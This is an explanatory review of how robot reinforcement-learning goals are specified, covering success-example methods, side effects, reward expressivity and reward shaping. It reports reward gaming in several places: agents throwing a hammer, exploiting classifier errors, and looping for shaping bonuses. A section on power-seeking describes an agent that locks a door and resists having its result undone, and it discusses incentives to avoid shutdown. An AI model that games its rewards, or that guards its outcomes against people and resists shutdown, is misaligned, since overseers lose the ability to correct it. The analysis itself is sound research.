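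Reaching with 100 examples, pushing with 20, and the drawer task with just one all performed about as well as they did with 200. Adding examples of failure didn't help. When the researchers trained the classifier to output 0 for starting states, performance stayed about the same on hammering and got worse on door opening.

The researchers also tried three tasks with camera images. In one, the arm had to reach for an object whose size changed in every episode. The agent couldn't change the size, so it could never reproduce any of its examples, but it still learned to reach the object. This is some evidence that it had learned what the examples had in common instead of memorizing them, though reaching is a simple task. On the table-clearing task, only recursive classification made progress.

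Neither the method nor any of its rivals learned image versions of the seven original tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect this is because learning from one's own predictions is generally difficult when the inputs are images. On their simpler image tasks, they processed the images with a network that had random weights and left it untrained, because training it often made performance worse.

The researchers also report that the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated. In the bin-picking task, the predictions were too low, and the researchers got much better results by training two classifiers and using the higher prediction instead of the lower one. A robot can still act well if poorly calibrated predictions rank its actions correctly, but a person can't rely on them to judge whether the robot will probably succeed.

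The method failed when the researchers gave it states from whole expert demonstrations instead of finished scenes. This is like adding state A of the chain to the success examples. If the mug can rest in state A, the agent gains little by pushing it further. SQIL also did worse with whole demonstrations, even though its designers intended it for them.

One way to use a demonstration is to infer a single goal from it. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, trained a model that does this while accounting for how hard each goal is to reach. If a robot's gripper passes over the middle of the table in nearly everything it does, a demonstration that also passes over the middle is weak evidence that the middle was the goal. A demonstration that ends in a rarely visited corner is strong evidence that the corner was the goal. A goal-conditioned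 policy then tries to reach the inferred goal.

### Fixed records and single examples

Recursive classification lets the robot practise as it learns. Hatch and colleagues wanted a method for agents that have only old records because practice is too expensive. Earlier methods for this setting trained a reward model on the success examples and used it to score the records. Hatch and colleagues instead started with the records, learning which states tend to follow which actions, and then applied that knowledge to the examples.

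Like C-learning, the model estimates how many times as likely a given state is after an action as it is overall. Suppose a push makes the scene in one photograph four times as likely as usual, and the scene in another twice as likely. The push's score is the average, 3. The agent prefers actions with high scores but gets a penalty for straying from the actions in the record. The scores describe what happened under the policy that produced the record, so the method improves on that policy once and doesn't guarantee the best possible result.

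On six simulated tasks, the method matched or beat two alternatives that learned a reward first. When pushing a block using camera images, it did as well with one example as with 200, while the stronger alternative did worse with fewer examples. This fits the researchers' explanation that a reward model has to learn from a few examples, whereas their model learns from a large record. In a version of the task where the gripper hid the block from the camera, their method succeeded in 51.9% of attempts and the stronger alternative in 33.9%.

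Even if one example is as good as 200, a test with a drawer suggests that a single goal photograph may not be enough. Hatch and colleagues trained the agent with the drawer in five positions and then moved it. A goal-conditioned policy ideally needs a picture of the drawer closed in its new position. Given only the old examples, the example-based agent consistently did better than a goal-conditioned one that averaged its actions over them. Both kinds of policy would face the same problem if the coaster moved. Success was lowest when the drawer was outside the range of training positions, so learning from several examples helped but did not remove the difficulty.

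### Reaching the first success

A photograph of a mug on a coaster doesn't help a robot that has never touched the mug. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) compare this to learning to load a dishwasher from examples of loaded dishwashers, which don't show the long sequence of actions required. To address this, they also provide examples of simpler tasks. For the mug, these could show the gripper touching or holding it.

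The agent learns a separate policy for each task. During an episode, a scheduler switches between them, for instance from reaching to lifting to the main task. All the policies learn from the shared record, so the main policy can learn from a grasp that the grasping policy made. After training, the robot uses only the main policy.

This variety caused a new problem. The agent came to overestimate the value of unfamiliar situations, such as holding two blocks at once or nearly inserting the wrong block, and then sought them out instead of the goal. Since no state should be worth more than success, Ablett and colleagues added a penalty for estimates that exceed the average value of the success examples:

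$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Q(s,a)-Q_{\max},0)^2+\max(Q_{\min}-Q(s,a),0)^2\big]$$

Here Q is the estimated value of an action, Q_max is the average estimate at the success examples, Q_min is the lowest value the rewards allow, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Q_max and λ are both 10, an estimate of 12 gets a penalty of 10 × 2² = 40, while any estimate between Q_min and Q_max gets no penalty.

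Ablett and colleagues tested the combination on 19 simulated tasks and two real ones. It learned faster than the alternatives, especially on the hardest tasks, such as inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimetre to spare. On a real arm, it learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL alone learned neither. Moving the arm by hand into the example positions took less than a minute. However, a printed tag on the drawer and another on the door gave their positions, so the robot didn't have to recognize either in an image.

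The simulated tasks came with a reward for success, so the researchers could also compare examples with the true reward. An agent that used the same scheduling but learned only from that reward never completed the two hardest tasks. Adding demonstrations to the examples lowered peak performance, probably because the agent earned as much for reaching an intermediate state as for finishing. Cutting the number of examples from 200 to 100 hardly affected performance on the insertion task, but cutting it to 10 made performance considerably worse.

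The extra examples require a person to convey part of how to do the task, which success examples alone had let them leave out. Someone has to decide that reaching and grasping are useful steps and collect examples of each. This is still less work than demonstrating the task, and the simulated block-handling tasks could share most of these examples. Ablett and colleagues also caution that the successful states in each of their tasks looked broadly alike, so they don't know how well the method handles several distinct kinds of success.

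Ablett and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the 2021 comparison. SQIL, which uses explicit rewards, nearly always did better than recursive classification in their tests. The 2021 version of SQIL had used a different loss function from the original, and its updates had not looked ten steps ahead, while those of recursive classification had. When Ablett and colleagues added the longer look-ahead to the 2021 code, the two methods performed almost identically. SQIL with its original loss function did better than both on average. The mathematical results still hold, but much of recursive classification's apparent advantage over SQIL probably came from looking further ahead.

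They also noticed that agents could score well on the door and hammering tasks by behaving oddly. In the original simulations, their own agents threw the hammer at the nail and hit the door handle without grasping it, so they built versions in which the hand could move only in small steps.

### Learned rewards in 2026

Newer work still passes success backwards through time but often adds information about failures. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a vision-language model on robots' own attempts, each labelled at the end as a success or a failure. The training target at the last step of an attempt is this label, and at every earlier step it is the model's own estimate for the next step, much as in recursive classification. The method doesn't use discounting, so all three states of the mug chain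 would get a value of 1 if success were certain.

Wu and colleagues explicitly use the estimate as a reward, after subtracting 1. Without the subtraction, a robot that earned 0.8 per step for looking likely to succeed could gain 40 points by delaying for 50 steps. With it, the robot would lose 10 points for the same delay. On simulated benchmarks, training with this reward improved success rates by 5.4% to 13.8% over the starting policy. In real-world tests, where the researchers kept updating the reward model as the robot changed, the improvement was 20% to 26%. Their method requires a judgement about every attempt used for training, whereas recursive classification needs only the initial examples.

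In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) also start from attempts that have already been judged. Their classifier estimates whether a state and action come from a successful or failed attempt. If its output is f, the robot gets a bonus or penalty proportional to log(f / (1 − f)), up to a limit, on top of the reward for finishing. An output of 0.8 gives a bonus as large as the penalty for 0.2. A classifier trained only to recognize finished scenes can't guide the robot along the way like this. Tsao and colleagues prove that when actions have predictable results, the extra reward doesn't change which policies are best. In their tests, it roughly doubled how fast vision-language-action models improved.

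Other teams still use a separate success classifier, which recursive classification was meant to make unnecessary. *PAKT* (2026) trains one for each of four robot assembly tasks, including inserting a peg and a memory module. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the classifier's score for the current camera images is above 0.85, and 0 otherwise. *VE2VF* (2026) uses a similar yes-or-no classifier for tasks that involve sustained contact with objects, because designing a detailed reward for every task would take too long. It adds human demonstrations and corrections so the robot doesn't have to find its first success alone.

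## What do example outcomes leave unsaid?

Even a learner that uses its success examples perfectly has to guess what they leave out. Photographs of finished scenes don't show how often the person tried each kind of outcome, which things in view matter, or what the robot is allowed to do to produce such a scene.

### How good is each outcome?

Suppose a person collects success examples while putting mugs away on two shelves, and an attempt succeeds if the rest of the household is happy with where the mug ends up. In 80% of the examples the mug is on the high shelf, and in 20% it is on the low one. It is tempting to conclude that the high shelf is better. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that a state s counts as success is

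$$p(\text{success}\mid s)=\frac{p(s\mid\text{success})\,p(\text{success})}{p(s)}$$

The examples supply only p(s | success). Because they include only successes, they don't show p(s), which is how often the person tried shelf s. Suppose 80% of the successes used the high shelf, and half of all attempts succeeded. If the person used the high shelf for 80% of attempts, its success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.5, and the low shelf's is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.5, so the shelves are equally good. If the person used both equally often, the high shelf's rate is 0.8 and the low shelf's is 0.2. If 90% of attempts used the high shelf, its rate is only about 0.44, and the low shelf's is 1.

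Any method that learns from success examples therefore has to assume something about p(s), as Eysenbach and colleagues point out. Recursive classification takes p(s) from the robot's record, and several earlier methods do the same implicitly. This can give badly wrong results when a person puts things away at eye level and the robot mostly works near the floor. If 20% of the robot's record involves the high shelf and 80% the low one, the formula gives 2 for the high shelf and 0.125 for the low one. A success rate of 2 is impossible, but the robot acts on how the two values compare, so it would treat the high shelf as 16 times as good even if it can barely reach it.

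Their alternative, robust example-based control, assumes the worst. It looks for the policy that does best when an imaginary adversary picks p(s) to make that policy's success rate as low as possible. Let qᵢ be the share of examples that show shelf i, ρᵢ the share of its discounted time for which the policy keeps the mug there, and uᵢ the share of the person's attempts that went there. The policy's success rate is p(success) × Σ ρᵢqᵢ/uᵢ, and the adversary chooses the uᵢ, which must add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ aᵢbᵢ)² is never more than Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ². Setting aᵢ = √(ρᵢqᵢ/uᵢ) and bᵢ = √uᵢ gives

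$$\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{\rho_i q_i}\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_i\frac{\rho_i q_i}{u_i}\Big)\Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)=\sum_i\frac{\rho_i q_i}{u_i}$$

The adversary therefore can't push the success rate below p(success) × (Σ √(ρᵢqᵢ))², which it reaches by making each uᵢ proportional to √(ρᵢqᵢ). The policy does best by making Σ √(ρᵢqᵢ) as large as possible. By the same inequality, with aᵢ = √ρᵢ and bᵢ = √qᵢ, this sum is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when ρᵢ = qᵢ for every shelf. The best policy thus covers all the examples in the proportions in which they occur.

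| Time on high shelf | Time on low shelf | Worst-case success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.10 |

This adversary may choose frequencies that imply a success rate above 1 on a shelf the robot never uses. Ruling that out raises the first figure to 0.44 and the last to 0.17, but the best policy stays the same.

The result has a neat connection to the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is H² = Σ (√ρᵢ − √qᵢ)², which works out as 2 − 2 Σ √(ρᵢqᵢ), so the worst-case success rate is

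$$p(\text{success})\left(1-\tfrac12 H^2\right)^2$$

The robust policy is therefore the one whose visited states are closest to the examples by this measure. The paper's lemma gives the worst case as 1 − ½H², but in the proof this whole expression is squared and multiplied by p(success). For the policy that splits its time evenly, the printed version would give 0.95 instead of 0.45. The error doesn't affect which policy is best.

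A policy that covers every kind of example offers good protection against mislabelled ones, since it still succeeds part of the time if somebody later discards some of them. But the proportions of the photographs also become part of the goal. In the earlier case, where 60 of the 80 photographs show the handle on the right, the robust robot will try to put it there three quarters of the time.

Recursive classification may already hedge like this if the robot keeps practising. Eysenbach and colleagues tested it on a simple navigation task with two clusters of success states. With a fixed record that covered the space evenly, the agent went straight to the nearer cluster. When it kept adding its recent attempts to the record, it visited both. This is probably because states it visits often become common in the record, which lowers their implied reward. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the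 process stays at the robust policy once it reaches it, but only under assumptions that most real tasks violate, and they don't prove that it gets there.

### Which features matter?

A photograph of a mug on a coaster also records the lamp behind it and the position of the robot's arm, but it leaves out everything behind the camera. Batra and colleagues note that when an object isn't visible in the goal image, every hidden position for it fits the image equally well, and that images are also a poor way to ask for one object inside another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FoAM*, encountered this problem in a task where a robot puts an object in a locker with several layers. Once the locker is closed, the picture is the same whichever layer the robot used, so they also gave it a written instruction.

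Batra and colleagues suggest replacing the single image with a video shot from well-chosen positions, or letting the robot explore the finished room before anyone disturbs it. Both show more of the scene, but they also give the robot more irrelevant detail to reproduce. The researchers therefore suggest also letting the robot explore rooms where the task is not done, so that it can work out which differences are important.

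In a simulator, irrelevant detail can ruin training. A program that uses complete later states as hindsight goals will count a correctly placed cube as a failure if the robot's arm is in a different position from the one in the goal. The remedy that Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, propose starts from the fact that an agent that reaches a state has also reached every set of states that contains it. An episode that ends with the mug on the coaster and the arm raised is also an example of getting the mug there with the arm anywhere. They attach a list of ones and zeros to each goal, called a query, which marks the numbers in the state that count. The distance to the goal becomes

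$$d_q(s,g)=\frac{\sum_i q_i\,(s_i-g_i)^2}{\sum_i q_i}$$

Suppose six numbers describe the scene: two for the mug's position, one for the angle of its handle and three for the arm's joints. The mug is off by 0.1 in each direction, the handle by 1 and each arm joint by 2. With all six numbers active, the distance is 13.02 / 6 = 2.17. With only the mug's position active, the distance is 0.02 / 2 = 0.01, so the task is nearly done.

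During training, the program pairs each hindsight goal with a randomly generated query, and afterwards the person chooses the query. This raised the average success rate from 24.5% to 55.0% across simulated manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms. Policies trained from the start on only the relevant numbers reached 60.6%, but each works for only one definition of success. A single network trained with queries could switch from goals about the cube's position to goals about the gripper's without retraining, though it still had trouble with goals that specified both the cube's position and its orientation. The queries made almost no difference in mazes where the state is just the agent's location and includes nothing irrelevant.

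A query needs numbers to select from, which a camera image doesn't supply. A query also refers to fixed values. If somebody moves the coaster, a robot that matches the mug's old position will put the mug on the bare table. The person cares about the mug being on the coaster, but a single reference state doesn't show whether the goal is that relation or the mug's position.

Several examples can indicate a goal through what they have in common. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to infer a goal this way from five photographs of success. Photographs taken on the same table may also share accidental features, such as a lamp, so the researchers first trained a classifier on many other tasks. For arranging objects, they used 122 tasks, each with roughly 25 images of success and 45 of failure. They placed the robot's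 arm at random in every image so that its position would not help predict success. After brief further training on five success images for a new task, the classifier's output can serve as a reward.

In a simulated 3D environment, agents trained this way reached the right object in 77.8% of 45 trials. Agents that tried to match the closest of the five images succeeded in 33% of trials when they compared pixels and in 44% when they compared compressed versions of the images. The classifier also did much better than these alternatives on a real robot that arranged pairs of unfamiliar objects, although it often failed when other new objects were on the table. In a rope-shaping task, many failures occurred because agents exploited errors in the classifier.

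How a system interprets the examples depends largely on the earlier tasks it was trained on. This assumes that the next person will care about the same kinds of things as the people before. If the direction of a mug's handle never mattered in training, someone who wants it to point towards the chair will probably find it hard to convey that with five photographs.

### What may happen along the way?

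Suppose a vase stands between the mug and its coaster. Pushing the mug straight to the coaster takes five steps and breaks the vase, while going around takes seven. In example-based control, the objective gives a value of γᵀ to reaching the coaster after T steps and staying there, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the direct route scores 0.59 and the detour 0.48. If broken glass doesn't affect whether a scene counts as success, the best policy is therefore to take the direct route and break the vase.

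If the vase is intact in every photograph, recursive classification might protect it. If the robot's record includes scenes with a broken vase, those scenes get an implied reward of zero because none of the examples look like them. But recursive classification protects the lamp in the same way, and methods that teach the robot to ignore the lamp can easily make it ignore the vase too. For example, a query that selects only the mug's position gives a perfect score to a mug on a coaster surrounded by broken glass.

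*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because doing so reduces the options available later. This is only somewhat reassuring, because it is a tendency across many possible reward functions, and the mug robot has only one, under which the vase is just an obstacle.

A final state also doesn't show whether the robot should stop once it gets there. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes transient goals, which a system can set aside once it reaches them, from invariant goals, which must keep holding. For a self-driving car, reaching the destination is a transient goal and safety is an invariant one. A photograph of the mug on its coaster fits either kind, since the person may want the robot to put the mug there and leave it, or to keep it there all day. A robot that maximizes discounted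 time in success states will try to keep it there, whichever the person meant.

If the coaster is in a locked drawer and the robot has no way of getting it out, every policy scores zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer asking for help to pushing the mug around. If forcing the drawer has a 1% chance of working, it scores higher than any alternative that has none. Agents that receive their goals in words can have similar trouble. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a computer-use agent that was asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, before YouTube existed. The agent sorted the videos by date and scrolled endlessly. But a person who uses words can at least add "and if you can't find it, tell me".

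### Would the agent defend the result?

An agent that scores points while the mug stays on the coaster seems to have a reason to stop people from taking the mug. In the simplest case in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), one state earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, and the optimal policy is to go to that state and stay there.

Suppose the robot can put the mug on the coaster now, but somebody will take it away for good after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. If the robot first spends three steps locking the kitchen door, nobody will ever touch the mug. This is worth 0.9³ = 0.73, so the robot locks the door. With a discount factor of 0.5, leaving the door unlocked is worth 0.999 and locking it is worth 0.125, so the robot leaves it unlocked. Locking the door is worth more only when the discount factor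 is above about 0.89, so only a fairly patient agent has this incentive. In its results on agents that avoid shutdown, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) similarly requires a discount factor close enough to 1, as well as a state that the agent can keep revisiting.

Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in many environments where someone can switch the agent off, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. But if the rewarded state is the one in which the agent is off, switching off is optimal. Likewise, if success depends only on the mug, a robot that has finished the job loses nothing by being off, unless somebody may move the mug and the robot would need to put it back, so its incentive is mainly to guard the mug. However, being switched off is itself a loss if the success examples all show the arm raised and the power light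 on, or if the training program gives no further reward after shutdown.

These results are about optimal policies. A robot whose training never included a person taking the mug away has had no chance to learn that locking the door helps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) objects more broadly that an agent won't necessarily pursue power whatever it has to sacrifice, even if power would help it reach its goals, because agents usually have several goals. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. This is a good reply to sweeping claims about all intelligent agents, and guarding a mug is a long way from disempowering humanity. It is less reassuring about an agent that only maximizes time in success states, because such an agent has no other goals to hold it back. The incentive is real for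 a patient and capable agent of that kind, but we don't yet know how closely trained agents will resemble one.

### What an unbroken vase can tell a robot

The person may not have to list everything the robot should leave alone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves, so a robot can learn about their preferences from how it finds the room. If an unbroken vase stands in a busy spot, people have probably been walking around it.

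Their method considers different rewards the owner, Alice, might have been pursuing before the robot arrived. For each candidate θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the scene s₀ that the robot sees:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0}p(\text{history}\mid\theta)$$

It then picks the θ that makes this scene most likely. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of breaking the vase each time she crosses the room if she doesn't care about it, and a 5% chance if she does. The vase survives ten trips with probability 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 if she doesn't care and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6 if she does, so an intact vase is about 600 times as likely if she cares.

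A robot can infer from a scene that people took care to avoid something only if carelessness would have left a trace. In the grid worlds used for the experiments, walking on a carpet leaves no mark, so the final scene does little to show whether Alice minds. Walking on a real carpet might leave marks, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a pristine carpet, from which a robot can infer that people have avoided walking there.

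Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the reward the robot had been given. The robot went around the vase even though it had been told only to reach a purple door. Simpler methods also kept the vase intact but failed in other scenarios. Penalizing any change to the scene led the robot to break a moving toy train, because that kept the train in one place. Penalizing the robot for making states unreachable avoided this but gave it no reason to do anything useful. The new method inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and the robot picked more.

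The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. Such a vase would survive whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was not evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase. The inference also depends on how long Alice is assumed to have been acting. An intact vase is stronger evidence that she cares about it after 100 steps than after ten, but picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that she doesn't much want apples.

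A harder problem is that the inferred reward tends to favour leaving everything as it is. The reasoning that protects the vase also suggests that the owner wants the mug left where it is, off the coaster. Somebody has to decide how to weigh the stated task against the inferred preferences, and the researchers tuned this weight. The method also doesn't detect preferences that people satisfy without effort, such as the preference for oxygen in the atmosphere.

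The 2019 method also needed a complete model of how the world works and hand-picked features, such as the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-picked features with learned ones and trained models to simulate backwards from the observed scene. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the agent learned to balance too, though less steadily. Because the snapshot came from a trained policy, this is evidence that one state can reveal a skill, but only indirect evidence about rooms people have lived in. Such rooms are harder to interpret. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, and a shared kitchen reflects compromises between several people.

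Newer systems can get this kind of knowledge from language models. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls worrying that a robot told to clean up a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards. A language model can now tell that the owner probably cares about it. She still worries that developers don't yet have a reliable way to build this knowledge into the objective they train a system to pursue, partly because rewording a question can reverse a model's answer. A robot could therefore have a model that predicts the owner would be upset by a broken vase, but still be rewarded only for where the mug ends up.

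## What can a hand-written reward say, and why is it hard to write?

The most straightforward way to protect the vase is to penalize the robot for breaking it. The direct route scored 0.59 and the detour 0.48, so a penalty worth more than 0.11 after discounting makes the robot take the detour. The penalty takes only one line of code, and anyone can later read that line and change the number. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, see this as an advantage over rewards learned from data, which usually come from large models that are slow to run and hard to correct when the agent misbehaves.

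A reward can also set an exchange rate between two things the person cares about. Suppose the mug is full of coffee, and the reward is −1 for every second the delivery takes and −c for every millilitre spilled. Without discounting, the scores are as follows.

| Delivery | Time | Spilled | Score if c = 0.1 | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 s | 10 ml | −4 | −13 | −103 |
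| Steady | 6 s | 2 ml | −6.2 | −8 | −26 |
| Slow | 15 s | 0 ml | −15 | −15 | −15 |

The fast delivery wins at the lowest penalty, the steady one at the middle penalty and the slow one at the highest. Somebody still has to choose c, the number of seconds that a millilitre of coffee is worth to them, and most people have no idea what that number is. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark about how hard it is to set a penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

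### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories.

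Four of the conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Completeness requires the person to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence requires someone who prefers A to B to also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

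Preferences that meet these four conditions give every history a number, its utility u. But the number belongs to the history as a whole, and a reward has to build it up step by step. For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which lets the utility of a step t followed by a history h take the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

with a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. For two possible continuations A and B, subtraction gives

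$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big)$$

A shared first step can therefore shrink or erase the difference between two continuations, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward on single steps can represent a person's preferences if and only if they meet all five conditions. Their result allows the discount to vary from step to step, so a reward with the usual fixed discount can express even fewer goals.

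### What single steps leave out

A reward that depends only on the latest step is called Markov, and nearly all reinforcement learning uses this kind. Abel and colleagues show that it can't express the simple task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. If the mug were on a table marked out in squares, the acceptable policies would be always pushing it north, always south, always east and always west.

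Suppose some reward made all four policies optimal, and the mug could start on any square. Since "always east" is optimal, pushing east is a best action on every square. Since "always north" is optimal, so is pushing north:

$$Q^*(s,\text{east})=V^*(s)=Q^*(s,\text{north})\quad\text{for every square } s$$

Here V* is the best return available from a square, and Q* is the best return available after a given push. Any policy that always takes a best action is optimal, so a policy that pushes east on some squares and north on others must be optimal. The mug then zigzags across the table, which the person didn't want. The task breaks the fifth condition because pushing east is better than pushing north after a push east, but worse after a push north.

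The fix is to add the direction of the last push to the state and reward the robot for pushing in that direction again. This works, but whoever writes the reward has to know in advance which facts about the past will matter.

Limits on averages cause a different problem. Suppose a café wants the quickest delivery that spills no more than 5 millilitres on average. It prefers the steady delivery to the fast one, which spills 10. Now suppose a coin toss replaces half the deliveries with slow ones. Mixing fast and slow deliveries spills 5 millilitres on average and takes 9 seconds, while mixing steady and slow ones spills 1 and takes 10.5. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the café now prefers the one with the fast deliveries, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same argument with an abstract example. The café's rule seems ordinary for a business rather than irrational,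 and many safety rules have the same form.

Attitudes to risk can also depend on the past. In another of their cases, an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses 0 or 1. If it wants a high average total but dislikes variation, it may do best to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. With a penalty of λ times the variance, this beats always choosing 1 when λ is above 2. A Markov reward can't produce this behaviour unless the state includes the number the agent received. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers similar tasks and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

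Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the settings they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. This doesn't tell us much about the tasks people want done, which are unlikely to resemble random sets of policies. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or determines that none exists, provided the environment is finite and fully known. Finally, they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them, so a person who writes a reward for one kitchen may have to write another for the next.

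### Seventeen ways of stating an objective

There are many alternatives to Markov rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It counts one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. The paper settles all 289 ordered pairs, including each method paired with itself. The result is only a partial order, because often each of two methods can express something the other can't. This is true of any two of the following five methods.

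| Method | What it scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Each step, given a limited memory of earlier events | Keep pushing in the direction of the first push |
| Linear temporal logic | Whether a statement about the whole run is true | Never touch the vase, and eventually put the mug on the coaster |
| Limit average reward | The average reward per step in the long run | Keep the mug on the coaster as much of the time as possible |
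| Regularized reinforcement learning | Rewards, plus how the policy spreads its choices over actions | Deliver the mug, but avoid erratic choices |
| Outer nonlinear reward | A function of the policy's expected return | Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for doing better |

Each of these can't express some objectives. Linear temporal logic gives only true or false, so in a predictable world it can't rank the fast, steady and slow deliveries in order. A limit average isn't affected by anything that happens only at the beginning, including how long the mug took to arrive. Reward machines, like ordinary rewards, can't make a policy's score jump when the policy changes by a tiny amount.

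The most expressive method is to rank all policies directly, which can express everything by definition but is impractical to write out. Other powerful methods are nearly as impractical. One combines many reward functions, and it needs one for every combination of state, action and next state to reach its full power, or 40,000 for a grid with 100 squares and four actions. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no method is both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. They proved the results about expressiveness but didn't test ease of optimization, so their judgement about that is an informed opinion.

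Goal states aren't among the 17, but by the same test they are less expressive than Markov rewards. Any goal state can be turned into a reward of 1 for being in that state and 0 otherwise, but the coffee reward can't be turned into a goal state. With a penalty of 1 per millilitre spilled, the ranking is steady, fast, slow. If the goal photograph shows a full mug, only the slow delivery succeeds. If the coffee level doesn't count, all three succeed and discounting favours the fast one. A photograph of a mug with 2 millilitres missing would favour the steady delivery, but a robot that later learned to deliver a full mug in six seconds would have to tip some out to match it. A large set of success examples could in principle convey the right weights through how often each outcome appears, though hardly anyone could choose photographs that precisely.

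### Paying for progress

To give an untrained robot something to learn from before its first success, designers often add bonuses for progress, which is called reward shaping. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each centimetre it moves the mug towards the coaster and loses nothing for moving it away. The mug starts 30 centimetres away, the robot moves it 10 centimetres per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. A straight delivery earns 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. If the robot then pulls the mug back 10 centimetres and pushes it forward again, forever, it earns a total of about 61.6.

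The obvious fix is to subtract 1 for each centimetre the mug moves in the wrong direction. Disturbing a delivered mug then lowers the robot's total reward, but because later penalties are discounted, the robot can still gain a little by pushing the mug forward and then back to where it started. This gives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, which is more than the robot gets for leaving the mug alone.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, closed the loophole. Their method gives each state a potential Φ(s), such as minus the mug's distance from the coaster, and adds the bonus

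$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for moving from state s to state s′. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. As T grows, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). For a mug that starts 30 centimetres away, this is 30, whatever the robot does.

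| Behaviour | Bonus for approach only | Approach minus retreat | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the mug to the coaster and leave it | 27.1 | 27.1 | 30 |
| Push it there, then back and forth forever | 61.6 | 23.3 | 30 |
| Never touch it | 0 | 0 | 30 |

A bonus whose total is the same for every behaviour can't change which behaviour is best. It can still help the robot learn, because different behaviours earn it at different times. Pushing the mug from its starting position towards the coaster earns 12 immediately, whereas leaving it there earns 3.

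The same result holds for each choice along the way. The value of an action under the original reward satisfies the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+F(s,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the reward with the bonus added, so the value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also showed that any bonus not of this form can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. In lecture slides on their result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away.

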